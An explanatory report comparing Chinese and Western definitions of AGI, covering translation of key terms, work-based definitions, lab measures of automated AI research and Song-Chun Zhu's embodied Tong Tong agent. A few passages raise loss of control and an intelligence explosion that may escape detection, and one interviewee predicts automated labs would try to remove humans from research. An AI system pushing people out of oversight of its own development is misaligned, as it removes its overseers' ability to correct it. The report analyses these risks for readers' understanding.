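# How AI Researchers in China and the West Define AGI and Judge Its Risks

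## The terms, the people and the evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human ability. For decades most AI systems did one job, such as playing chess or recognising faces. A general system would handle problems across many fields, including ones its builders had not foreseen. Several leading AI companies in the United States and China name AGI as their goal, and the Chinese government put the term into its Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Researchers in both countries and in Europe disagree about what AGI is, how to build it and how dangerous it would be. Some mean a system that can do most paid human work. Others mean a mind that learns through a body, as a child does. Company founders use the term to describe a mission, and marketers use it loosely. Some of this disagreement is about AI and some comes from translation, so this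 report defines the terms before it compares opinions.

### Where the two terms came from

The scientists who founded AI research wanted to build a thinking machine. Wang (2007) recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence* that most of the field turned to narrower problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original one had proved so hard. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, belonged to a small group that wanted to return to the original goal. Many of them saw AGI as the original AI, with "general" added to distinguish it from the narrower work.

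Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and they thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not much like the phrase, but he used it for the book (published in 2005 by his account and in 2006 by Wang's) and kept using it until others did too. He later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Gubrud was describing AI that would rival the human brain and could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence.

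Wang, a colleague of Goertzel's, proposed the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), according to William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that Goertzel preferred its word order, "general artificial intelligence", to that of his own term but feared that people would misconstrue the acronym GAI. By June 2007 Wang was lecturing on AGI at a seminar in Shanghai.

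The meaning of "general" was unclear even inside that circle. Goertzel conceded that no real intelligence is totally general, and Wang lists four readings of the word. Critics of the field sometimes take it to mean able to solve every problem, which no AGI researcher has proposed. The common reading is able to solve every problem humans can solve, and people who hold it tend to see large language models, the text-trained programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, as the right path. Some theorists mean able to solve every problem that a computer could solve in principle, an exact standard that no real machine can meet. Wang himself aims to build a system that can *try* any problem it can represent, with no promise of success. Two Americans can therefore misunderstand each other about AGI even though they share a language.

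### Translating 通用人工智能

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 combines 通用, "general" or "for general use", with 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". A translator can write "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". An American official who reads "AGI" in a translated Chinese plan may conclude that Beijing has joined a race to build a human-level mind, whereas "general-purpose AI" suggests versatile software for factories and offices.

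Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, emphasized that the English and Chinese terms differ in word order. The English phrase contains the words "general intelligence", which psychologists use for the common factor behind a person's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel had considered this association one of the phrase's strengths, but Hannas and colleagues considered it a defect because it ties the goal to the human mind and brings in emotion, consciousness and morality. In the Chinese phrase, "general" modifies "artificial intelligence" as a whole, which removes the association. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they took the Chinese term to mean more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of, equal or exceed human intelligence. They wrote "general AI" and hoped to get rid of "AGI" altogether.

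Hannas and Chang expressed a different view when they spoke to Kuo. Their team had by then studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They said both countries are talking about the same end goal. CSET's translators have not always treated the terms as interchangeable. They used "general purpose AI" in translating Yuan's (2025) *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, which reports an interview with the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu. In a note citing the 2022 study for a fuller discussion, they explained that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition. That may be true of most texts, but it fits this one poorly because Zhu wants a machine that reasons and values things as people do.

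The positions conflict less than they seem to. An author who writes "AGI" in brackets treats two labels as equivalent, but that doesn't show what he means by either. For example, the Chinese scholar Liu Yongmou uses "AGI" for the Chinese term in the English abstract of *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of AGI"), and complains that technical writers have no consistent definition of it. The term "general-purpose" is also compatible with the founders' meaning. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the field's foundations, describes AGI research as work that treats intelligence as "a general-purpose capability". The main disagreement is about a stronger sense that "AGI" has since acquired in American debate, where it often means a threshold close at hand, beyond which the economy and the balance of power change permanently.

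The date of a government text also matters. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) that readers could safely take the official term, 通用人工智能, to mean general-purpose AI in 2017 but can no longer do so. Qian's evidence is the new Five-Year Plan, whose drafters treat 通用人工智能 and general-purpose large models (通用大模型) as separate items. They would not have needed both terms if the first meant only versatile models. This is good evidence that officials now mean something beyond today's products, but it does not settle whether they mean a human-level mind.

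The evidence from the years between fits a gradual but uneven change. The China analyst Kyle Chan counts one passing use of the term in the 2017 national AI plan, in his newsletter essay *Does China care about AGI?* (2026). According to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, April 2023 was the first time the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, promoted general AI in an account of one of its meetings. The party newspaper, *People's Daily*, then explained the term by contrasting it with "specialised" AI, and Chan takes this as a sign that officials meant general-purpose AI. But the passage he translates equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes it as drawing inferences the way a person does, which supports the other reading at least as well. The official account of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI did not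 mention AGI or superintelligence, as Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*.

Not everyone sees a change in China's official interest in AGI. A contributor to China Brief (2025), a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, finds that it has been continuous since the 2017 plan. But the plan refers to AGI only in one passing phrase, which is weak evidence that a sustained interest began then.

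### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security", which have different meanings in English. AI safety usually means preventing a system from doing harm, whether by mistake or by pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Security means protecting a system, or a country, from people who want to harm it.

In April 2025, a Politburo session instructed the authorities to "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", in the translation by CSET (2025). A researcher in California will think of systems that escape their operators' control. But the Chinese word translated as "safety" can also mean "security", which would make the sentence an order to guard AI against hackers, foreign interference and political trouble. The neighbouring words, "reliability" and "controllability", make "safety" the more likely meaning here but don't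 rule out "security".

Chinese drafters and professional translators have rendered 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", differently for the same text. The drafters of a national standard for chatbots and similar services used "security" in its English title, but CSET's translation, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, uses "safety" in most places. The Chinese title of the final version contains 安全 twice, once in each sense. CSET translates that title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, under the heading "Cybersecurity Technology".

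This ambiguity can make agreement look closer than it is. In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and the internet security firm Qihoo 360, signed a pledge on AI 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has written that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans do. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) presents the pledge as an example of imagined convergence. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2024) note that the word's double meaning often makes it unclear which extreme risks a Chinese speaker has in mind. But a reader who always takes it to mean "security" will miss the scientists who are worried about catastrophe.

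### Four more terms

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid rise in AI ability that this loop might cause. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

Writers often conflate self-improvement with an intelligence explosion, and loss of control with superintelligence. But self-improvement could proceed too slowly to count as an explosion, and people could lose control of a system well short of superintelligence. Some of these terms keep the same meaning in China and the West. In a speech that Chan quotes, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a starting point on the way to a superintelligence that improves itself.

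### Who is being compared

Academic scientists, people at companies and officials talk about AGI for different purposes. Scientists at universities and research institutes defend theories of intelligence. Researchers and founders at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, or DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot in China, must also attract staff and money. Officials must think about budgets, jobs and public order.

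Many supposed national differences come from comparing one country's company heads with the other's officials. Chan finds Chinese policymakers largely silent about a race to AGI, while Chinese founders discuss it freely. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination. The two countries seem far apart if we compare Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with China's State Council, but much closer if we compare him with Liang or Wu.

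The term "the West" also needs care, because Europeans can't be assumed to share Silicon Valley's views. Chan suspects that the United States is the outlier, and that Beijing's view of AI as a powerful but not history-ending technology is close to that of much of the world.

Some people belong to several groups at once, so a label such as "the Chinese view" or "the academic view" would describe any of them only partly. Song-Chun Zhu taught for many years in the United States, most recently at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-run laboratory. He is also a dean at Peking University and sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body. Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI before he joined the Chinese technology company Tencent. He was a principal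 researcher there when he spoke at the January 2026 meeting covered in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at its 2025 session.

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian examined "Way to AGI", an online hobbyist community that claims eight million members. Among hundreds of documents, she found two articles about AGI as a concept. Most of the rest taught people to build simple chatbots and sell them. Qian advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to decide first what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

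### What the evidence can bear

Surveys are the only source in which many people answer the same question, but those who reply may differ from those who do not. A poll with a few dozen respondents in China is too small to represent the country's researchers, and researchers of Chinese origin who work in America are no substitute for them. Wording is a particular problem on this subject, because a respondent who takes 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, to mean versatile software will give an earlier arrival date than one who takes it to mean a human-level mind.

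Interviews allow follow-up questions, but journalists choose prominent people, who often have an interest in promoting their own work. Qian notes that Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, set out his vision of AGI in an interview just before the company sold shares to the public. In remarks reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu dismisses most company talk of AGI as a way to raise funds and attract attention, though he has an interest too, as the head of an institute committed to a rival approach. Claims made out of self-interest can still be true, and Qian gives weight to the fact that founders, professors and state-linked scientists in China describe similar designs despite their different incentives. The Geopolitechs newsletter adds that a company's statement is often one person's opinion, because the company has no agreed definition of AGI.

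Speeches, essays and official texts are plentiful, but people choose their words to suit an audience. Chinese scientists face political limits on what they may say in public, and they have reason to describe their plans in the government's language. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify AGI research by creatively interpreting AI Plus, the official policy of using AI across the economy. Researchers at American companies are less constrained, though they have to consider their employers and confidentiality agreements. Some foreign readers suspect that Chinese warnings about AI are a show for outsiders. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* answers this suspicion well by pointing out that many of the statements come from speeches given in Chinese to audiences in China and were not promoted abroad.

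Leaked remarks attract readers because the speaker did not expect them to become public, but that also makes them hard to check. The leaker chooses which passage to release, and readers seldom learn what came before it or whether the wording is exact. A leak deserves the most weight when it agrees with something the speaker has said publicly.

All of these sources contain errors of translation and transcription. In the English text of Zhu's remarks on Geopolitechs, for example, his virtual child Tong Tong must find out who is responsible for a "streamed cat", presumably a stray one. That error is harmless, but a similar error in "safety" or "general" could misrepresent a researcher's views on AGI or its risks.

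Counting how often researchers use a term is riskier still. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that it feeds records of its AI agents' work directly back into training, in what it calls a "self-evolving closed loop". Its researchers never used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, a phrase from Silicon Valley. Qian thinks this was because they were writing for readers who care about the government's targets for AI adoption, not because they were hiding anything.

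## AGI as the automation of work and of AI research

Researchers at American frontier labs freely use the phrase "recursive self-improvement," which Qian describes as their dominant working theory of how to build AGI. The theory fits a definition of AGI as a system that can do people's jobs. Under that definition, AI research is the most useful job to automate first, because a system that could do it would help build systems to do the others.

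### OpenAI's definition

The best-known definition of AGI in terms of work comes from OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the Charter as a plan to make machines smarter than people. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AGI first, typically once the rival has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. To tell when that promise applies, people must decide what counts as AGI, and each part of the definition is open to argument.

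"Most" means more than half, but OpenAI didn't specify half of what. Suppose desk workers make up 40% of a country's workforce and earn 60% of its wages. A system that outperformed all of them but could do no other work would be AGI if we measure by share of wages, but not by share of workers.

"Economically valuable" limits the definition to paid work. This excludes raising one's own children, which takes a good deal of intelligence but is unpaid. The definition does include plumbing, nursing and restaurant cooking, although a program on a server can't do any of them.

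"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person to direct every step, but it can't mean total independence, since human employees also take instructions and ask questions. OpenAI set no limit on how often a person may step in. It also didn't specify whether a system must outperform an average worker or an expert, or whether a system that does better work at ten times the cost "outperforms" anyone. The plural "systems" is another loophole, because a large collection of specialised programs could meet the definition together even if none of them were general.

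OpenAI has not kept to this wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which was online in 2024, described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning jobs. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles focus less on a future AGI and more on present questions of power. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, one of its main investors, has also depended on AGI. In October 2025, the two companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, but the announcement gave no definition for the panel to apply.

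Despite these gaps, there is a good case for defining AGI by work. The definition doesn't require a theory of intelligence, which researchers have argued about for seventy years without agreeing. It also addresses whether AGI could replace people, which is what most of them want to know about it. Paid work is also harder to game than an exam. Developers can train a model on questions like the exam's, but an economy contains thousands of different jobs, and an employer who gets bad work will stop paying for it.

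### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could use everything available to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video and the internet, and could carry out tasks lasting days or weeks as a capable employee would. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together. Amodei summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

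Amodei's standard is higher than the Charter's in that it compares AI with Nobel laureates rather than ordinary workers. It is lower in that his system could exist without a robot capable of changing a bed or wiring a house, and so might fail the Charter's test if "most" work turned out to be physical. His description also includes speed and number of copies, which reflect computing supply as much as intelligence. They matter to his argument because a million fast copies of a good researcher could do far more research than the original.

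### Why the labs start with AI research

AI research is unusually easy to automate. It is done on computers, so automating it doesn't require robots. Much of it is programming, where a test can often show within minutes whether an attempt has worked. The people who build the models also use them for research, so they can spot and correct failures quickly.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected a similar sequence. AI would first make researchers faster, mainly at coding. It would then handle whole parts of a project while people kept control of the overall direction, and finally run complete research cycles alone. One professor predicted that companies would by then see humans as the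 bottleneck and try to remove them.

The most detailed public argument for this sequence is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026. They divide building a model into engineering (writing code and running the training) and research (deciding what to try and interpreting the results). Engineering has changed most. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

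Claude has also become good at experiments with a fixed goal. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude must make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so they don't measure how much faster Anthropic could train a real model. They do show a large improvement between models on the same task.

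In a more ambitious trial, a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

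The remaining part of research is choosing what to work on, which researchers often call "taste". Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step from the same point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. This test favoured the models because the researcher had chosen poorly in every case. When Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude is often useful to a researcher who has taken a wrong turn, but its judgement is still well short of a good researcher's.

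Favaro and Clark reply that taste may matter less than scientists like to think. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a model larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that work. Even if Claude never acquires taste, each person could direct far more work than before. They add that AI may lack taste only for a while and then learn it, as it learned to explain jokes. The first reply is a convincing case for faster research. It doesn't show that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, which requires AI to choose the direction of research too. For that, the argument relies on the second reply, which is more speculative.

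### From automated research to rapid progress

In theory, once AI can do the whole job of AI research, a lab could add researchers by running more copies of its model instead of hiring and training people. The copies would find better ways to train models, and the lab would use these to train a new model that does better research than the last, continuing the loop. The pace would then depend on how much computing power the lab has and how efficiently the models use it.

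Whether the loop produces an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the problems get harder. Suppose the first new generation of models takes a year to develop and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation is also one and a half times as hard to develop as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third a little under seven. Each takes a quarter less time than the last, so even an unlimited number of generations would take no more than four years in total. If each generation is instead two and a half times as hard, the second takes fifteen months and the third almost nineteen, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. Nobody has established the real figures, and many academic researchers doubt that they would produce an explosion. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, warns that such an explosion may be difficult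 to detect or to rule out in advance.

The parts of the process that AI can't speed up set another limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people take as long as before to do the remaining 10%, the whole process becomes ten times as fast. Anthropic has already reached this kind of limit, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Training runs and experiments also take time and chips, regardless of who designs them.

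The labs know about these limits and still expect the loop to matter soon. OpenAI predicts in *Built for broad benefit* that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The easiest prediction to check is Amodei's, quoted by Qian, who said in January 2026 that AI could do most, if not all, of what software engineers do within six to twelve months. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies. Writing most of the code is still less than doing most of the job, because engineers also decide what the code should do and check that it does it.

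### How the labs measure automated research

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision.

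OpenAI supported the claim with figures on how its own staff use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than the humans worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain the equipment.

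eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many people they could replace, because an agent that runs for eight hours may accomplish more or less than a person does in one. Success rates are more informative, and by an AI classifier's judgement they rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents produced. OpenAI also cautions that the number of experiments per researcher has risen along with its supply of computing, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

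Later that month, Anthropic published a different kind of measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, saying it wanted to show the public how far AI is building its own next version. Its index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached AL5. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

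Under the definition, a person still sets and oversees the work that Claude "leads", so the 26% figure does not mean that Claude runs a quarter of the company's research programme. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and it acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Other labs don't have to use the same method, so their figures might not be comparable.

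Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. METR, an American organisation that tests what AI models can do, reviewed the account of the risks from automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

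METR then got much closer access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company let it share its main conclusions about risk while redacting most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. So even if the labs' figures are right, it is still unclear how much faster AI is advancing as a result.

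### Scoring a range of abilities

Some Western researchers have tried to define AGI by what a system can do on a broad set of tasks, whether or not anyone would pay for them. *Levels of AGI* (2023) proposed rating systems on performance and generality. It was written by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top tenth, and a "virtuoso" one the top hundredth. A "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The team rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI. They treated autonomy as a separate question, because people may choose to keep a very capable system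 under close supervision.

This scale has several levels instead of a single threshold, so two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can still agree on which level has been reached. But the team left the list of tasks for later work, and without that list the word "most" causes the same problem as it does in the Charter.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and more than two dozen co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its tests on a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, which yields ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and long-term memory. Each ability contributes up to 10% to a total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%. GPT-5 scored close to zero on storing new long-term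 memories.

A profile of this kind shows where a system is weak, which neither the Charter nor a count of automated tasks can do. The total score is less useful because it weights all abilities equally for convenience. A system that excelled at everything else but couldn't remember the previous day would score about 90%, though few employers would find it useful. The tests also assume that doing well on one kind of mental test goes with doing well on others. This tends to be true of people, so psychologists can infer a good deal from a short examination. AI models have much more uneven abilities, so a high score is a weaker guide to what they can do outside the test.

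### Objections to the definition by work

Physical labour is the most obvious difficulty. The Charter doesn't exclude it, but the labs' evidence for progress towards AGI comes almost entirely from work at a computer. Amodei's system has no body, and the DeepMind team deliberately left out physical tasks. A company could therefore announce AGI even if its system couldn't replace most cleaners, builders and nurses, and critics could correctly reply that the system had failed the Charter's test. Favaro and Clark answer that robotics might quickly follow once AI can improve itself, because better AI would help to design and control robots. They give little evidence for this expectation, and they accept that intelligence alone can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for decades. A more careful definition would be "most work that people can do remotely", which would be easier to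 test but less impressive.

The definition also shifts as the economy changes. Two centuries ago most people worked on the land. Machines now do most of that work, but they aren't considered AGI, in part because people moved to other jobs. The same could happen with AI. As AI makes a task cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, and the remaining human work becomes a larger share of the total. OpenAI predicts this shift in its own laboratories, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' time. AI systems could keep improving for decades without ever doing "most" of the work that is valuable at the time. The simplest fix is to use the jobs people held at a set date, such as 2018, when OpenAI wrote the Charter, but AI would then be measured against an outdated economy.

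The last objection is that the definition leaves out how a system learns. Imagine two systems that can both do a thousand jobs. One was trained on records of each job, using vast amounts of data and computing power. The other learned each job in a few weeks, as an apprentice would. Both meet the Charter's definition, but only the second could take on a job that nobody had prepared it for. Yann LeCun, a French AI pioneer, goes further and argues that language models are the wrong foundation for human-level intelligence.

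Morris and her colleagues defend the focus on results. They would say that whether the accounts are correct matters both to an employer and to the accountant who has lost her job. The labs can also reply by pointing to recursive self-improvement. If AI can do AI research, a model doesn't need to be able to learn a new job by itself, because an automated laboratory can identify the gap and train a successor that can do the job. The labs' current measures mostly track coding and well-specified experiments, so they can't yet show whether this would be quick and cheap enough to match a person who learns on the spot.

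## AGI as a mind that learns through a body

A person can pick up an unfamiliar job in weeks because she already knows a lot about objects and other people. She knows that tipping a full cup spills it, and that a colleague who keeps looking at the clock wants to go home. Children learn such things by acting and watching what happens, mostly before they can read. Many senior Chinese scientists think AGI must learn them in a similar way, and they favour embodied AI, which perceives and acts through a robot or a simulated body. They therefore define AGI by how a system perceives, acts, learns and forms goals, so a program that did most paid work might still not qualify.

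### Song-Chun Zhu's definition

Zhu has worked out this idea in the most detail. In a 2025 conference talk, summarised in ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, he described AGI systems as points in a space with three parts: cognitive architecture (C), or how the components of the agent's mind fit together; skills (U); and values (V), or what the agent wants. Two household robots with identical skills would be different agents if only one cared about tidiness. An agent grows in stages, as a child does, by moving through this space.

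The agent gets its goals from its values, whereas a chatbot gets them from its user. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, gives the example of a monkey whose hunger makes it want bananas. It can't jump two metres, so it climbs the tree. The paper calls this a "value-causality-behavior chain". A household robot with suitable values would likewise go to a crying baby even if nobody had trained it for that situation. Peng and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting preferences that an agent brings to every task, such as a liking for cooperation. AI engineers already use "value" for the reward a system expects when it pursues a particular task.

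The agent also needs a model of other people. In this scheme, the physical state of a room includes where the keys are, and its social state includes where each person believes the keys are. An agent that tracks both can help someone who is looking for the keys in the wrong drawer.

Zhu calls the approach behind language models "large data for small tasks", because developers use trillions of words to train a model on the small task of predicting the next one. He wants "small data for large tasks", just as a child who has seen a few cups can drink from, wash or hide almost any cup. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that he once compared China's own language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

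He is harsher about companies. Besides accusing them of using AGI to raise money, he said in his remarks on Geopolitechs that most of their people who talk about AGI have not researched it deeply. In an interview reported by Yuan, he described a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in which other countries can't overcome their lack of data, computing power and chips. He argued that this narrative discourages investment elsewhere and draws capital to the United States, where it pays for the next round of research. He may be right about the money, but that wouldn't make the companies' claims false.

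### Tong Tong, from a toy room to a town

Zhu calls Tong Tong "the first AGI agent". It appears as a little girl in a simulated world, which his team has expanded in stages. The agent first learned to pick up and stack toys from a table in a small room. In a larger room, it could walk, dance and turn somersaults. The team then added an apartment with a washing machine and a simulated family, including grandparents and a younger brother, followed by a kindergarten and finally a town. In the town, the agent had to go back and forth between different people to find out who was responsible for a cat. Stacking toys requires some grasp of physics, living with a family requires attention to what others want, and the cat problem requires the agent to make its own plan.

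Zhu's institute released version 3.0 of Tong Tong in March 2026. *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* ("Version 3.0 of Tong Tong, the world's first general intelligent agent, makes its debut") (He, 2026) reports that the agent learns on its own initiative and can look for books and videos online, and puts its mental level at that of a child of five or six.

The ages claimed for Tong Tong are inconsistent. The summary of Zhu's 2025 talk gives an age of three to four years on his own test. A feature in *Science*, reproduced in Peking University Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), describes growth from a three-year-old in 2024 to a six-year-old in 2025. That would make version 3.0 no older than its predecessor, and perhaps younger. The team may have changed the agent or the way it assigns ages, but none of these accounts gives the scores needed to tell.

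If the demonstrations are typical, they show that an agent with built-in motives can choose its own tasks in a varied simulation and combine movement, conversation and planning. This doesn't establish that the agent has the mind of a five-year-old, because a child can cope with homes that no programmer has modelled, where objects slip, tear and get sticky. Zhu's team also built the agent, its world and its test, so the evaluation was not independent. The agent's access to books and videos makes it harder to attribute its progress to "small data". The most useful further evidence would be a comparison with a language-model agent on the same tasks in the same town.

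*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) shows how much a simulation can simplify. It describes tests of a value-driven agent in TongSim, a simulated household. The ten scenarios combined five personalities with two starting conditions, such as "rested and full" or "exhausted and hungry". The software described the household to the agent in formal statements, equivalent to "the cup is on the table", and the agent chose from a set of symbolic actions, so it didn't have to recognise a cup or work out how to grip one. This is a reasonable way to study motives, but it leaves out much of what an agent is supposed to learn through a body. The agent's value system also relied on a language model.

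Zhu wants to go beyond single agents, because he thinks a social mind can't develop alone. In October 2024 his colleagues launched a simulation of Optics Valley, a district of Wuhan, using anonymised data on 1.18 million people. He hopes to progress from simulating communities to simulating cities and then whole civilisations.

### The Tong Test

Peng and colleagues named their test after 通 (*tong*), the first character of the Chinese word for "general". They argue that AGI should handle an unlimited range of tasks, generate tasks for itself, share human values, understand cause and effect, and have a real or simulated body.

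They define a task as *T* = (*φ*<sub>initial</sub>, *φ*<sub>target</sub>). Each *φ* is a set of situations that share the features that matter. For "fill the cup", the first set contains every situation where the cup is empty and the second every situation where it is full, whatever else is in the room. Software can then generate new tasks by combining different objects, positions, beliefs and actions.

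The test measures an agent's values and five abilities: vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning. Each of the six has five levels, and the agent's result is six numbers. The levels for abilities are based partly on the milestones of infant development, while those for values range from survival needs to the good of a group. Clearing a table might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in motor skills and reasoning. To test values, the examiners give the agent no instructions. They might leave a cup at the edge of a table and see whether the agent moves it.

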